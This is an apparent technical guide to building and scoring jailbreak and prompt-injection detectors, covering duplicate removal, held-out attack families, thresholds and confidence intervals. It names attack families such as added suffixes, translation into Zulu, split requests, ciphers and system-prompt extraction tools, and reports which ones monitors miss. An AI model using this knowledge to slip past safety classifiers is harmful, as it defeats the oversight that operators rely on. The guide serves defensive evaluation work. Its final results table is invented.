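Jaccard similarity, the usual measure of overlap between two texts, compares their shingles, which are short overlapping pieces of text. It is the number of distinct shingles that both texts contain, divided by the number that appear in either. For example, if the shingles are pairs of neighbouring words, "tell me how to pick a lock" and "tell me how to pick the lock" have six each. They share four of the eight distinct pairs, so their similarity is 0.5.

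Comparing every pair is slow, since 100,000 records form about five billion pairs. MinHash replaces each text with a short list of numbers. It applies, say, 112 hash functions to every shingle in a text and keeps the smallest value from each function. The chance that two texts have the same smallest value under one function equals their Jaccard similarity, so the share of the 112 values that match estimates that similarity.

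Locality-sensitive hashing then avoids most of the comparisons. It cuts the list of values into b bands of r values each, and compares two texts only if they match on at least one whole band. Two texts with similarity s match on a given band with probability s^r. They therefore match on at least one band with probability 1 − (1 − s^r)^b (*Towards EnergyGPT*, 2025).

*Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), a paper on cleaning multilingual training text, uses five-character shingles, 14 bands of 8 values and a cut-off of 0.8. The table compares this setup with one that splits the same 112 values into 28 bands of 4.

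| Jaccard similarity | Chance of comparison, 14 bands of 8 | Chance of comparison, 28 bands of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 56% | over 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With 14 bands, the program misses about 8% of pairs with a similarity of exactly 0.8. This hardly matters when cleaning a huge collection of web pages, but an evaluator with a smaller dataset can handle the extra false candidates from the second setting, which misses almost no pairs above the cut-off.

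### What text matching misses

Jaccard similarity is low when a short text sits inside a long one. If a 20-word request is pasted into a 1,000-word role-play, the request makes up only about 2% of the combined text. Searching for long shared sequences of words solves this problem. Narendra (2026), in *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)*, counted the prompts in each dataset that shared 13 consecutive words with a prompt in another. But a prompt of fewer than 13 words can never match under this rule. In the attack dataset AART, no prompts matched on 13 words, but 4.7% matched on seven.

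Neither method detects paraphrases or translations. To find these, the evaluator can compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with 1 meaning the same direction. Narendra treated a cosine similarity of 0.85 as a strong paraphrase match. About 15% of AdvBench prompts had such a match in another attack dataset, although few shared a 13-word sequence with a prompt in another dataset. About 10% of HarmBench prompts had a strong paraphrase match. Narendra left both datasets out, but an evaluator short of data could keep them and group the matching records.

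Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much text matching can miss. They searched a language model's training data and paired programming problems from a benchmark with items that taught the solution but expressed it differently. None of the standard methods they tried removed more than 6.5% of these pairs. The figure is probably too pessimistic for copied jailbreaks, because they also counted training items that posed a more general problem than the benchmark's. Still, it is a good reason not to rely on text matching alone.

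An embedding model that has learned little about Base64 or Zulu may place an encoded or translated request far from the original. Embeddings may also place requests on the same topic close together even when their meanings differ, such as a request for a bomb recipe and a question about how police find bombs. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore used embeddings only to find candidate pairs, then had a language model judge each pair. Checked against human labels, the language model recognised at least 96% of equivalent pairs, but it missed 30% of the pairs in which the training item covered only part of a problem from one of the benchmarks.

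### Choosing a cut-off

No similarity cut-off works for every dataset or embedding model. Among the pairs that Spiesberger and colleagues sampled, 60–85% of those with similarities above 0.8 were true duplicates, and the rest were merely similar. Almost none of the pairs with the lowest similarities were true duplicates.

An evaluator can make the same measurement on a small scale by sorting candidate pairs into bands by similarity, reading perhaps 50 from each, and asking whether someone who had memorised one record could label the other without understanding it. The cut-off should be low enough to include most of the pairs where the answer is yes. A cut-off that is too high leaves copies in training and inflates the score, while one that is too low removes training data unnecessarily and makes the test harder than it should be. It helps to report results at two cut-offs.

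*Refnd* (Lavertu, Côté and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a method for splitting biological data, recommends choosing the cut-off to suit the intended use. It suggests sampling data from real use, measuring each record's distance from its nearest training record, and choosing the cut-off that gives the test set similar distances. This would work well for harmless prompts, which an operator can sample from ordinary traffic. It is harder for attacks, because an operator cannot sample attacks that nobody has noticed.

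### From pairs to groups

If record A is a near-duplicate of B, and B of C, all three belong in the same group, even if the similarity between A and C is below the cut-off. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* joins linked pairs this way and keeps one text from each group. For a test split, the evaluator can keep all the texts, provided each group stays on one side of the split. For example, *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) pairs each prompt injection that activates only on a trigger with a nearly identical ordinary injection, and gives both the same group label so the random split can't separate them.

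The held-out family already determines which attacks are in the test. So if a group contains both a test record and a training record, the training record has to be removed, even if its label puts it in a different family.

Long chains of links can join most of a dataset into a single group. Lavertu and colleagues divide large groups into clusters that have many links inside and few outside. They assign whole clusters to training or test, then delete every training record that still has a link to a test record. Dalton and colleagues train on older web pages and test on newer ones, then drop test pages that are too similar to a training page. Many phishing sites come from ready-made kits, but the researchers usually can't tell which kit made a page, so they use similarity in place of the kit's identity.

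For a held-out family test, it is better to delete training records than test records, because the whole family then stays in the test. Deleting test records would leave only the family members least similar to the training data, so the detection rate would no longer describe the whole family.

### Templates and requests

Grouping records by shared ingredients can fail when each record combines more than one. Suppose someone applies 500 jailbreak templates to the same 20 harmful requests, making 10,000 prompts. Linking every two prompts that share a template or a request would join all 10,000 into one group, leaving nothing to hold out. For example, template 1 with request 1 shares a template with template 1 with request 2, which in turn shares a request with template 2 with request 2.

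A random 80/20 split is no better. Each prompt shares its template with 19 others and its request with 499 others, so practically every test prompt has both its template and its request in the training set. Holding out 100 templates removes the template overlap but leaves all 20 requests in both training and test. To remove both overlaps, the evaluator has to hold out templates and requests together, as with techniques and sources in the previous section.

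| Split | Test prompts | Training prompts | Discarded | Still shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 80/20 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 0 | templates and requests |
| 100 templates held out | 2,000 | 8,000 | 0 | all 20 requests |
| 100 templates and 4 requests held out | 400 | 6,400 | 3,200 | neither |

In the last split, the test prompts combine the 100 held-out templates with the 4 held-out requests, and the training prompts combine the other 400 templates with the other 16 requests. The remaining 3,200 prompts are discarded because each combines a held-out template with a training request, or a training template with a held-out request, so they can't be in training or in the main test.

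Prompts with only one new part are still useful for diagnosis. Half of them have a new template and a familiar request, and the other half have a familiar template and a new request. If the classifier catches 60% of the first half and 95% of the second, new templates are the main difficulty. The evaluator can also rotate the split. With the templates in five blocks of 100 and the requests in five blocks of four, each round can test one template block combined with one request block, so 25 rounds test every prompt exactly once.

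Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, ran a test of this kind on real classifiers. The attacks included encoded requests, built from five encodings and six opening phrases, and requests split into pieces using a similar set of patterns. Akhi trained a text classifier on data with neither type, then added 24 examples to the training data and tested the classifier only on attacks that shared no template ingredient with them. Accuracy rose from 80.6% to 97.6%. It was 97.2% on attacks that did share ingredients, so shared templates had not inflated the score in this case, but an evaluator can only find that out by running the stricter test.

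### Checking the finished split

The final check uses the earlier similarity measures. The evaluator finds the closest training record for each test record, then looks at the distribution of these similarities and reads the closest pairs. This is worth doing even after careful grouping. Lavertu and colleagues still found a few pairs above their cut-off after the split, because their fast search for similar records is approximate.

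It also helps to check whether a trivial feature, such as length, predicts the label. In an early version of the data for *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, attacks had a median length of about 20 words and harmless texts about 120, so a classifier could score almost perfectly from length alone. The researchers then placed the attacks inside longer documents. Akhi found that guessing the label from an instruction's position in the prompt was right only 54.4% of the time.

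### How much duplicates change the score

In *From Data Leak to Secret Misses*, Soltaniani and Ghafari (2026) studied programs that find passwords and access keys left in source code. They counted two records as exact copies if the 200 characters of code on each side of the secret were identical. In SecretBench, the dataset that most such programs rely on, 69.3% of the 97,479 records had an exact copy, another 8.7% had a near-duplicate, and 22.0% were unique.

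They trained four models on a subset of 23,352 records and tested them in three ways. The table shows the share of real secrets each model found.

| Model | Random split of all records | Random split, one copy of each record | Unique records only in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT, fully fine-tuned | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| LSTM | 94% | 84% | 79% |
| GraphCodeBERT, frozen, with a small classifier | 93% | 83% | 80% |
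| Random forest | 86% | 71% | 56% |

GraphCodeBERT is a language model for code, and an LSTM is an older kind of neural network for sequences. The random forest lost 30 percentage points between the first test and the last, but the fully fine-tuned language model lost only 6. Duplicates therefore distorted both the models' scores and the comparison between them.

Some of the fall in the middle column may come from less training data, since removing the copies left only 10,226 records. A smaller training set can't explain the fall in the last column, where the models trained on all the duplicates. But unique records might be harder to classify for other reasons, so leakage may not account for the whole fall.

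Lavertu and colleagues predicted how well small proteins kill bacteria, controlling for the amount of training data. With a random split, the correlation between predicted and actual potency was 0.66 for a neural network and 0.60 for a simpler linear model. With their similarity-based split, it was about 0.51 for both. In one random split, the network's correlation was 0.73 on test proteins at least 80% identical to a training protein but 0.50 on those at most 50% identical. The first group had 1,494 proteins and the second only 231, so the overall score mostly reflected the easy cases.

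None of these experiments used jailbreaks, and the size of the effect depends on the data and the model. An evaluator can measure the effect by scoring the same classifier separately on test records with and without a close match in the training data.

### Harmless records need holding out too

Splitting the harmless records at random is an easy mistake, even when the attacks are separated carefully. It makes the false-positive rate look too low, because the classifier has already learned in training that prompts from the same sources are harmless.

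Leakage of harmless records can also raise the reported detection rate. The evaluator sets the threshold using harmless records, and a classifier tends to give very low scores to those it has effectively seen before. Suppose 1% of fresh harmless prompts score above 0.70, but 1% of harmless prompts with copies in training score above 0.45. An evaluator who uses the copied prompts will set the threshold at 0.45, report a false-positive rate of 1%, and count every attack that scores between 0.45 and 0.70 as detected. In real use, the same threshold would flag far more than 1% of harmless prompts.

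Fomin found this kind of overlap in the 18 public datasets, with an exact-duplicate rate of 10.5% across datasets. All the duplicates were harmless prompts, such as common instructions and email headers. When the evaluator holds out one dataset, copies of its prompts in the other datasets stay in training, so Fomin can't be right that holding out whole datasets eliminates this leak. Removing those copies would probably lower the held-out accuracy on harmless prompts a little.

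Akhi's results show how much new harmless wording can matter. The classifier was 100% accurate on a random split. Akhi then held out three types of attack and used new documents, attack wording and harmless instructions in the test prompts. The classifier still caught every attack of a familiar type, but it flagged 21.5% of the harmless prompts in which a document contained an ordinary instruction, such as a request to correct a date. These false positives did not appear on the random split, and they would not have appeared in a test that held out only attacks.

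The harmless test records should also include the forms that the held-out attacks take, such as encoded text. The 24 extra examples that improved Akhi's classifier were all attacks, and the classifier learned from them to flag encoded text. In a further test with encodings and layouts that were not in the dataset, the extra examples raised detection of encoded attacks from 23.3% to 96.0%, but the share of harmless encoded prompts that the classifier allowed fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. If all the harmless test prompts had been in plain English, the test would have shown the improvement but not the rise in false alarms.

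Narendra's design is a good model for holding out both attack and harmless records. Each round holds out one attack source and one harmless source, trains on the rest, and tests on the held-out pair. With six attack sources and four harmless ones, this takes 24 rounds. That requires more computation than holding out attacks alone, but it prevents a classifier from doing well just by recognising a familiar source of harmless prompts.

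### Auditing a near-perfect result

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* reports the near-perfect held-out results mentioned earlier (99.98% detection and no false positives). Its detector, AdvGuard, looks for extraction attempts spread over a series of related queries. It links each query to the most similar earlier one, and a neural network then classifies the resulting graph using only the strength and arrangement of the links, not the words of the queries.

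All four families can be used to extract hidden instructions, though PromptFuzz is a more general tool for testing prompt injection. All four also produce many variations on similar prompts. Even though the held-out family's wording is new, it may therefore look almost the same as the training families to a classifier that measures only the similarities between queries.

The researchers split the harmless prompts 70/20/10 into training, validation and test sets without holding out any source. Each prompt was in only one set, but the test prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts. The paper's main experiments use harmless prompts from five datasets, including school maths problems and sentences from film reviews, which are unlikely to resemble a series of extraction attempts.

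The detector did raise false alarms in another test in the same paper, which mixed the four attacks with WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. It flagged 3.4% of the harmless queries. One query in ten was an attack, so about 24% of the flagged queries were harmless. The count of zero false alarms in the held-out test also leaves some uncertainty about the true rate, and the next section explains how to calculate that uncertainty.

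The held-out test was also easier than the paper's ordinary test, in which the attacks were hidden in a stream of harmless queries.

| Attack | Detected when held out | Detected in mixed traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated paraphrasing | 100% | 91.1–100% |
| PromptFuzz | 100% | 93.3–99.9% |
| LeakAgent | 100% | 94.1–99.5% |
| PLeak | 99.9% | 94.4–98.7% |

Unfamiliar attacks should not be easier to detect than familiar ones. They probably appear easier here because the held-out test counts whole graphs, while the mixed-traffic test counts single queries. The detector needs about 30 related queries before it classifies a graph, so a simpler check of each prompt has to catch the earlier queries.

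Tuning can also cause a leak. The researchers chose the minimum graph size by comparing detection rates, which in one example rose from 45% with a minimum of 5 queries to 98% with a minimum of 30. The paper describes making this choice once for the whole system, rather than separately for each held-out family with that family's data excluded, so the held-out attacks may have influenced it.

The result supports a narrower claim, that a classifier trained on three tools that send many similar extraction queries can distinguish a fourth such tool's queries from harmless prompts drawn from familiar sources. To support a broader claim about new attacks, the researchers would need to hold out a harmless source in each round and include a family that works differently, such as one that extracts the instructions through a few questions that look unrelated.

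### Keeping some families sealed

Even a perfectly separated test becomes less reliable if the developer keeps using it to make decisions. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a classifier, each with a true detection rate of 60% on attacks from new families, and chance moves each measured score by about 5 percentage points. The best of the 20 will score about 69% on average. If the developer picks that version and reports its score, about 9 points of it will be due to chance.

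The remedy is to make decisions on some families and report results on others. With eight families, a developer might use five for development and seal three:

1. Remove duplicates and merge similar families before any tuning, using a script and a reference classifier that is not under test.
2. For each setting, hold out each of the five development families in turn, train on the other four, and average the results.
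3. Choose the setting with the best average and write it down, along with the method for setting the threshold.
4. For each sealed family, train with that setting on the other seven families and test on the sealed one. Do this once.

The developer should not read the sealed attacks or examine the classifier's mistakes on them before step 4. If the developer then changes the classifier because of the results, the sealed families become development families, and the next final test needs new sealed families.

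Three sealed families may be too few to say much about new attacks in general. Nested testing gets a result for all eight families by holding out each one in turn. In each round, the developer compares settings using only the other seven families, trains a classifier with the best setting on those seven, and tests it on the held-out family. With ten settings, this takes 8 × (7 × 10 + 1) = 568 training runs, compared with 5 × 10 + 3 = 53 for the sealed version. This is practical for probes, which train in seconds, but may not be for large text classifiers. The best setting can also differ between rounds, so the results measure the whole tuning procedure rather than any one classifier.

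Narendra's study shows how easily a nested test can leak. The classifier reads one layer of a language model, which Narendra had to choose. For each held-out pair of sources, Narendra compared the layers using only the remaining sources, which is sound. But a deployed system needs a single layer, so Narendra averaged these comparisons over all the rounds and used the layer with the best average in every test. Each source was held out in some rounds and used to compare layers in others, so every test source influenced the choice. The effect is probably small, because many neighbouring layers did about equally well. Narendra could have avoided the leak by reserving a few sources for the final test before comparing any layers.

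## Setting the threshold and reporting uncertainty

A clean split between training and test data produces scores the evaluator can trust. Before an operator can act on those scores, someone must still choose a false-positive rate, find the threshold that produces it, and judge how well the resulting detection rates predict whether the classifier will catch the next attack.

### How many false alarms an operator can afford

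Suppose an AI service handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier with an 80% detection rate flags 80 of them. If its false-positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 10,000 harmless conversations, so only about one flag in 126 is correct.

The share of flags that are correct is the classifier's precision. If a share p of all conversations is harmful, the detection rate is D and the false-positive rate is F, then

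precision = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F).

When p is tiny, lowering F helps far more than raising D.

| Classifier | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 80 | 10,000 | 0.8% |
| Detection raised to 100% | 100 | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| False-positive rate cut to 0.01% | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| False-positive rate cut to 0.001% | 80 | 100 | 44% |

Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detectors in 2000. Erbacher wrote in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) that researchers still had no clear understanding of how low a false-alarm rate needs to be.

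Benchmarks hide the problem because attacks are common in them. If half the test records were attacks, the same classifier would have a precision of 99.9% and an F1 score of 0.89. On the service's traffic, its F1 score would be 0.016. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) leaves out F1 for this reason and reports the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate. In practice, the false-positive rate to use depends on how many flags people have time to review. The paper's limit of 10% suits a comparison of monitors, but it would mean a million false flags in the example above.

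The acceptable rate also depends on what a flag does. Cunningham and colleagues built one system whose first stage sends about 10% of traffic to a second, more accurate classifier. This takes some computing time but doesn't block anybody. A classifier that refuses requests outright needs a much lower rate.

The false-positive rate also has to use the right unit. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages would flag about 4.9% of harmless 50-message conversations if its errors were independent. Errors tend to cluster within a conversation, so the true figure would probably be lower, but the evaluator should measure it directly. Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds by the share of harmless conversations with any flag, because a single false flag can interrupt a session.

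### Why the threshold should come from harmless traffic

Tuning the threshold on the held-out family makes the test easier, and a small adjustment can greatly change the result. When Tehabsim and colleagues tested one detector on a family of suffix attacks, it caught 11.4% of them at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. An evaluator who looked at those attacks before setting the threshold could justify a slightly lower one and report perfect detection.

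Attacks from the training families are legitimate to use in setting the threshold, but they can mislead. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds that minimised a weighted mix of missed attacks and false alarms on validation data, which they kept different in kind from the test data so that the thresholds wouldn't be tuned to the test. However, if the known attacks all score very high, a method like this can raise the threshold a long way without missing any of them, and new attacks with middling scores then fall below it. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) avoids this by taking the lowest threshold that keeps alarms on streams of prompts from known sources within fixed limits, and it uses nothing from the held-out source.

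The harmless records used to set the threshold should resemble the traffic the classifier will screen. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested the prompt-injection detector ProtectAI-v2 on the same jailbreaks with four thresholds, each set at a 1% false-positive rate on a different collection of harmless prompts. The detector missed 13.6% of the attacks with one threshold and 94.7% with another. Some harmless documents scored so high that a 1% false-positive rate required the maximum threshold, at which the detector missed more than 98% of the attacks hidden in such documents.

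A threshold set on real conversations from one service can also flag a different share of conversations from another. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) sets thresholds that flag 1% of 10,000 prompts from WildChat. The same thresholds flag 2.0–3.6% of prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real chatbot conversations. Alfano and colleagues fixed their thresholds at a level that flagged 5% of difficult harmless conversations in validation. With those thresholds, their probe flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions but 5.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity.

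The best source is therefore the operator's own recent traffic. It will contain a few unnoticed attacks, but these hardly affect the threshold when misuse is rare. In the example of 10 million conversations, even if all 100 harmful ones scored above a 0.1% threshold, they would make up only about 1% of the conversations above it.

The sample also has to be large. If k of n harmless records score above the threshold, the true false-positive rate is about k/n, with a standard error of about √k/n. A thousand records are enough to roughly set a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, since ten score above it and the standard error is 0.3 percentage points. For a 0.1% rate, only one of the thousand scores above the threshold, so the true rate could easily be double or half the target. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of that 0.1% target takes about 100,000 records.

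### From curated prompts to real users

Tehabsim and colleagues studied this problem with four detectors that read a model's internal signals:

- MTK compares a prompt with 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. At each layer of the model it sorts them by distance from the prompt and records the average position of the nearest harmless ones. An isolation forest then flags prompts whose positions change across the layers in an unusual way.
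- GradSafe compares the gradients a prompt produces, meaning the changes it would make to the model's parameters in training, with those of safe and unsafe examples.
- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the model's hidden states.
- A linear probe learns to separate MTK's harmless and harmful references.

For comparison, they included a detector based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. They ran all five on four older open models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B.

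They first set each threshold to give a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of instructions written for training chatbots. They then measured false positives on ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real users.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
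| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

With only 200 prompts, chance alone could produce a false positive rate of up to about 9%, but most of the rates are higher. Setting MTK's threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave fewer false positives, so sample size wasn't the main cause. Leakage explains part of the problem for MTK and the linear probe, because some of their harmless reference prompts also came from Dolly. GradSafe and the perplexity detector had no link to Dolly and still produced too many false positives, so the prompts themselves must also differ.

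The low thresholds had made detection look much better than it was. On Llama-2, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of attacks across the twelve jailbreak families with the Dolly threshold, but 57.0% with a threshold set on ToxicChat.

### Families that a good average hides

At the corrected threshold, MTK's results varied widely between families and between models. The table shows five of the twelve families, with thresholds set to give 5% false positives on real users' prompts.

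| Family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA (adds a suffix to the request) | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100.0% | 2.6% |
| Zulu (translates the request) | 3.4% | 75.2% | 68.8% | 10.8% |
| AutoDAN (evolves jailbreak templates) | 93.6% | 95.6% | 10.8% | 74.4% |
| DrAttack (splits the request) | 58.4% | 86.2% | 12.4% | 78.8% |
| PAIR (rewrites with a language model) | 76.8% | 82.8% | 90.6% | 72.6% |
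| Average of all twelve | 57.0% | 74.2% | 60.8% | 55.4% |

On Llama-3, MTK's AUROC for SAA was 0.918, yet it caught only 0.2% of the attacks. On average, an attack scored higher than about 92% of harmless prompts, but MTK flagged only prompts that scored higher than about 95% of them. Similarly, MTK caught only 0.7% of attacks in the second version of SAA, which used 850 different requests. When the researchers removed the suffixes from those requests, it caught 96.9%, so the suffixes had prevented MTK from flagging most of them.

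A low detection rate can also mean that the detector is bad at ranking attacks above harmless prompts. The linear probe on Llama-3 had an AUROC of 0.586 for SAA, little better than guessing, so no sensible threshold would have helped. The perplexity detector caught every SAA attack on three of the four models, even at a 1% false-positive rate, because the suffixes are odd text. It did badly on fluent attacks, so it is more useful alongside other detectors than in place of them.

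At a 1% false-positive rate, none of the four internal detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average on any model. MTK on Llama-3 had the highest average AUROC, 0.962, but caught only 17.4% of attacks.

Tehabsim and colleagues then tried to close the gap by replacing 200 of MTK's harmful references with prompts that resembled SAA attacks. As a control, they replaced the same references with ordinary harmful prompts. They reset the threshold each time. The figures below are averages over three sets of references.

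| Model | SAA, control | SAA, similar references | Other eleven families, control | Other eleven families, similar references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100.0% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100.0% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

The new references solved the problem on Llama-3 and Vicuna but made detection of the other families somewhat worse. On Mistral, they made all the results worse. A developer who adds examples of a missed family to a detector therefore needs to retest it on all the other families.

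The study has limits. The models are old, the attackers did not adapt to the detectors, and the researchers used their own adaptation of GradSafe on three of the models. They calculated error margins by resampling prompts within each family, and they note that these margins don't cover new jailbreak strategies.

### Why the number of families matters most

NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The two are easy to confuse, but the second is harder to estimate because the benchmark is only a sample of that population. In a held-out family test, the relevant sample is the set of attack families.

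The six detection rates for Zaro's random forest make a good example: 0.988, 1.000, 0.481, 0.573, 0.940 and 0.588. An interval for the average over families takes four steps:

1. The mean is 4.570/6 = 0.762.
2. The standard deviation of the six rates is 0.238.
3. The standard error of the mean is 0.238/√6 = 0.097.
4. With six families there are five degrees of freedom, for which the 95% value of Student's t is 2.57. The margin is 2.57 × 0.097 = 0.25.

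The average is therefore 76%, plus or minus 25 percentage points. Treating the 14,642 test records as independent would reduce the margin to about 3 points, but that margin describes only how precisely the test measured these six families. Testing another million port scans would reduce it further without helping to predict the result for a seventh family.

The wider interval rests on three assumptions:

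- The six families are like a random sample of the families the classifier will meet.
- Their results are independent.
- The rates follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution.

None of these assumptions quite holds. Attackers choose their methods, so the next family won't be a random draw. The results aren't independent, because any two rounds share four of their five training families. Cross-validation has the same kind of overlap, and *A U-statistic estimator for the variance of resampling-based error estimators* (2013) cites a proof that no unbiased estimate exists for the variance of a cross-validation result. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide to analysing grouped data, warns that t-intervals of this kind are often "not nearly conservative enough" when there are few groups.

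The interval assumes a bell-shaped distribution, which fails near 100%. Three of the six rates are close to 100% and the other three are near 50%, so the interval runs from 51% to an impossible 101%. Cutting it off at 100% doesn't fix the assumption, so it is better to print the six rates next to the interval.

Resampling by family avoids the impossible values. The evaluator draws six families at random from the six, allowing repeats, takes their average, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these averages runs from about 60% to 92%. This range is narrower than the t-interval, but that doesn't indicate greater precision, because six families are a small sample and resampling can never produce a family harder than port scans. Resampling individual records instead would repeat the original mistake.

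All these intervals concern the average, and an operator may care more about the next family. Medical researchers have a similar problem when they combine trials and want to predict the result of a new one. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* gives the usual formula for a prediction interval:

mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²),

where τ² is the variance of the true rates between families, SE is the standard error of the mean, and t has two fewer degrees of freedom than there are families. Using the variance of the six rates for τ² gives 0.762 ± 2.78 × 0.258, or from about 5% to 148%. So the six results hardly narrow down the seventh at all. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, add that with few trials, a single interval may cover far more or less than 95% of new results, even if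 the method is right on average.

If the seventh family comes from the same source as the first six, the chance that it will be the hardest yet is one in seven, whether or not difficulty follows a bell curve.

Comparisons between classifiers can be more informative because both are tested on the same families. The random forest beat XGBoost by an average of 36 points over the six families. Comparing them family by family gives a margin of error of 31 points, so the difference is probably real. Ignoring the pairing would give a margin of error of about 49 points, which is too wide to tell whether the difference is real.

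### Which average to report

The same results can produce very different headlines.

| Summary of Zaro's results | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Every family counts equally | 76.2% | 40.2% |
| Every test record counts equally | 85.1% | 70.0% |
| Worst family | 48.1% (port scans) | 4.2% (password guessing) |

The family average suits a question about new kinds of attack, because a rare family is as good an example of a new kind as a common one. Its weakness is that a very small family, such as Zaro's web attacks, can change the average as much as a large one.

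Weighting each family by its share of traffic gives an estimate of the share of attacks caught, provided the weights match the attacks the operator faces. The weights in the table don't match them, because Zaro capped each family at 5,000 test records. Even weights taken from last month's attacks would soon be out of date if attackers moved to whichever family got through.

For that reason, the worst family matters most against a determined attacker. But the lowest of several noisy results is likely to be too low, and that family may rank last only by chance. The random forest's rates for port scans, password guessing and web attacks were all between 48% and 59%, so another sample could easily have changed their order. The evaluator should name the worst family and give its size.

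### Repeated runs

Retraining a classifier with different random seeds shows how much of its result is luck. Across Zaro's five seeds, the random forest's average for port scans had a margin of 40 points. Tehabsim and colleagues ran MTK with 50 seeds on each of four models. The seeds MTK's developers released gave the best average AUROC on three models and the second best on the fourth. On Mistral, the released seed caught every SAA attack, while the median over the 50 seeds was 30.3%. The researchers draw no conclusion about why the developers picked those seeds, but anyone who tested only the released version would have overestimated MTK's typical performance.

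Choosing a good seed is reasonable if the choice uses only the training families. Kramár and colleagues trained probes with many seeds and found that the probes that did best in validation also tended to do better in the test. In a held-out family test, the evaluator should repeat the selection procedure in every round.

Running more seeds does not increase the number of families tested, so the evaluator should average the seeds within each family and calculate the interval from the six averages. If every family had given the same rate with all five seeds, the repeated runs would have added no information, yet treating the 30 results as independent would shrink the margin from 25 points to 8. The same applies to repeated answers to one question. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for analysing evaluations, cites work by Miller in which grouping such answers properly made standard errors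 more than three times larger.

### When the classifier makes no mistakes

A count of zero also has a margin of error. If the true false-positive rate is F, the chance of seeing no false positives in n independent harmless records is (1 − F)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving gives F ≈ 3/n, an approximation that works well when n is above 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this formula, called the rule of three, to surgeons who reported operations without complications.

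No false positives in 1,000 records is therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3%, or 30,000 false flags in 10 million conversations. To show that the rate is below 0.001%, the evaluator would need about 300,000 harmless records with no flags. Alfano and colleagues report that some of their language-model judges flagged none of 3,217 coding sessions. For these judges, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.09%, and the slightly stricter method they used gives 0.12%.

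The records must be independent and come from the kind of traffic the classifier will monitor. A thousand prompts made from ten templates are closer to ten independent records than to a thousand. The limit of 0.12% applies only to coding sessions. At the same setting, one of those judges wrongly flagged 0.27% of harmless cybersecurity questions.

The same rule applies to perfect detection. A classifier that catches all 200 attacks in a family may still miss up to 1.5% of similar ones. For small families with a few misses, a Wilson interval is safer than the usual formula based on the normal curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against that formula for any evaluation with fewer than a few hundred data points. If a classifier catches 50 out of 50 attacks, for example, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 93% to 100%.

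### A results table to copy

The table below is for an invented classifier that screens whole conversations. The operator accepts a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In every run, the evaluator sets the threshold on 50,000 harmless conversations from one month of the service's traffic, then measures false positives on 50,000 from the following month. The training data contains none of these conversations or their near-duplicates. Each family has five runs with different seeds, and the interval for the average across families is a t-interval calculated from the six family means.

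The evaluator should report all of this next to the table, along with how they defined and merged the families. The column of distinct requests shows when a large family contains little variety. The last row shows how the same method scores on familiar attacks.

| Family held out | Attacks | Distinct requests | Detection rate, mean of five runs | Lowest and highest run | False-positive rate, following month | AUROC |
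|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 900 | 150 | 88% | 84–91% | 0.11% | 0.99 |
| Persuasion | 500 | 150 | 81% | 76–86% | 0.10% | 0.98 |
| Split requests | 200 | 100 | 64% | 52–75% | 0.12% | 0.97 |
| Translation | 200 | 100 | 57% | 31–80% | 0.13% | 0.96 |
| Added suffixes | 100 | 50 | 42% | 8–90% | 0.12% | 0.95 |
| Cipher | 100 | 50 | 22% | 15–30% | 0.12% | 0.91 |
| Average, families equal | – | – | 59% (95% interval 33–85%) | – | 0.12% | 0.96 |
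| Average, attacks equal | 2,000 | – | 75% | – | – | – |
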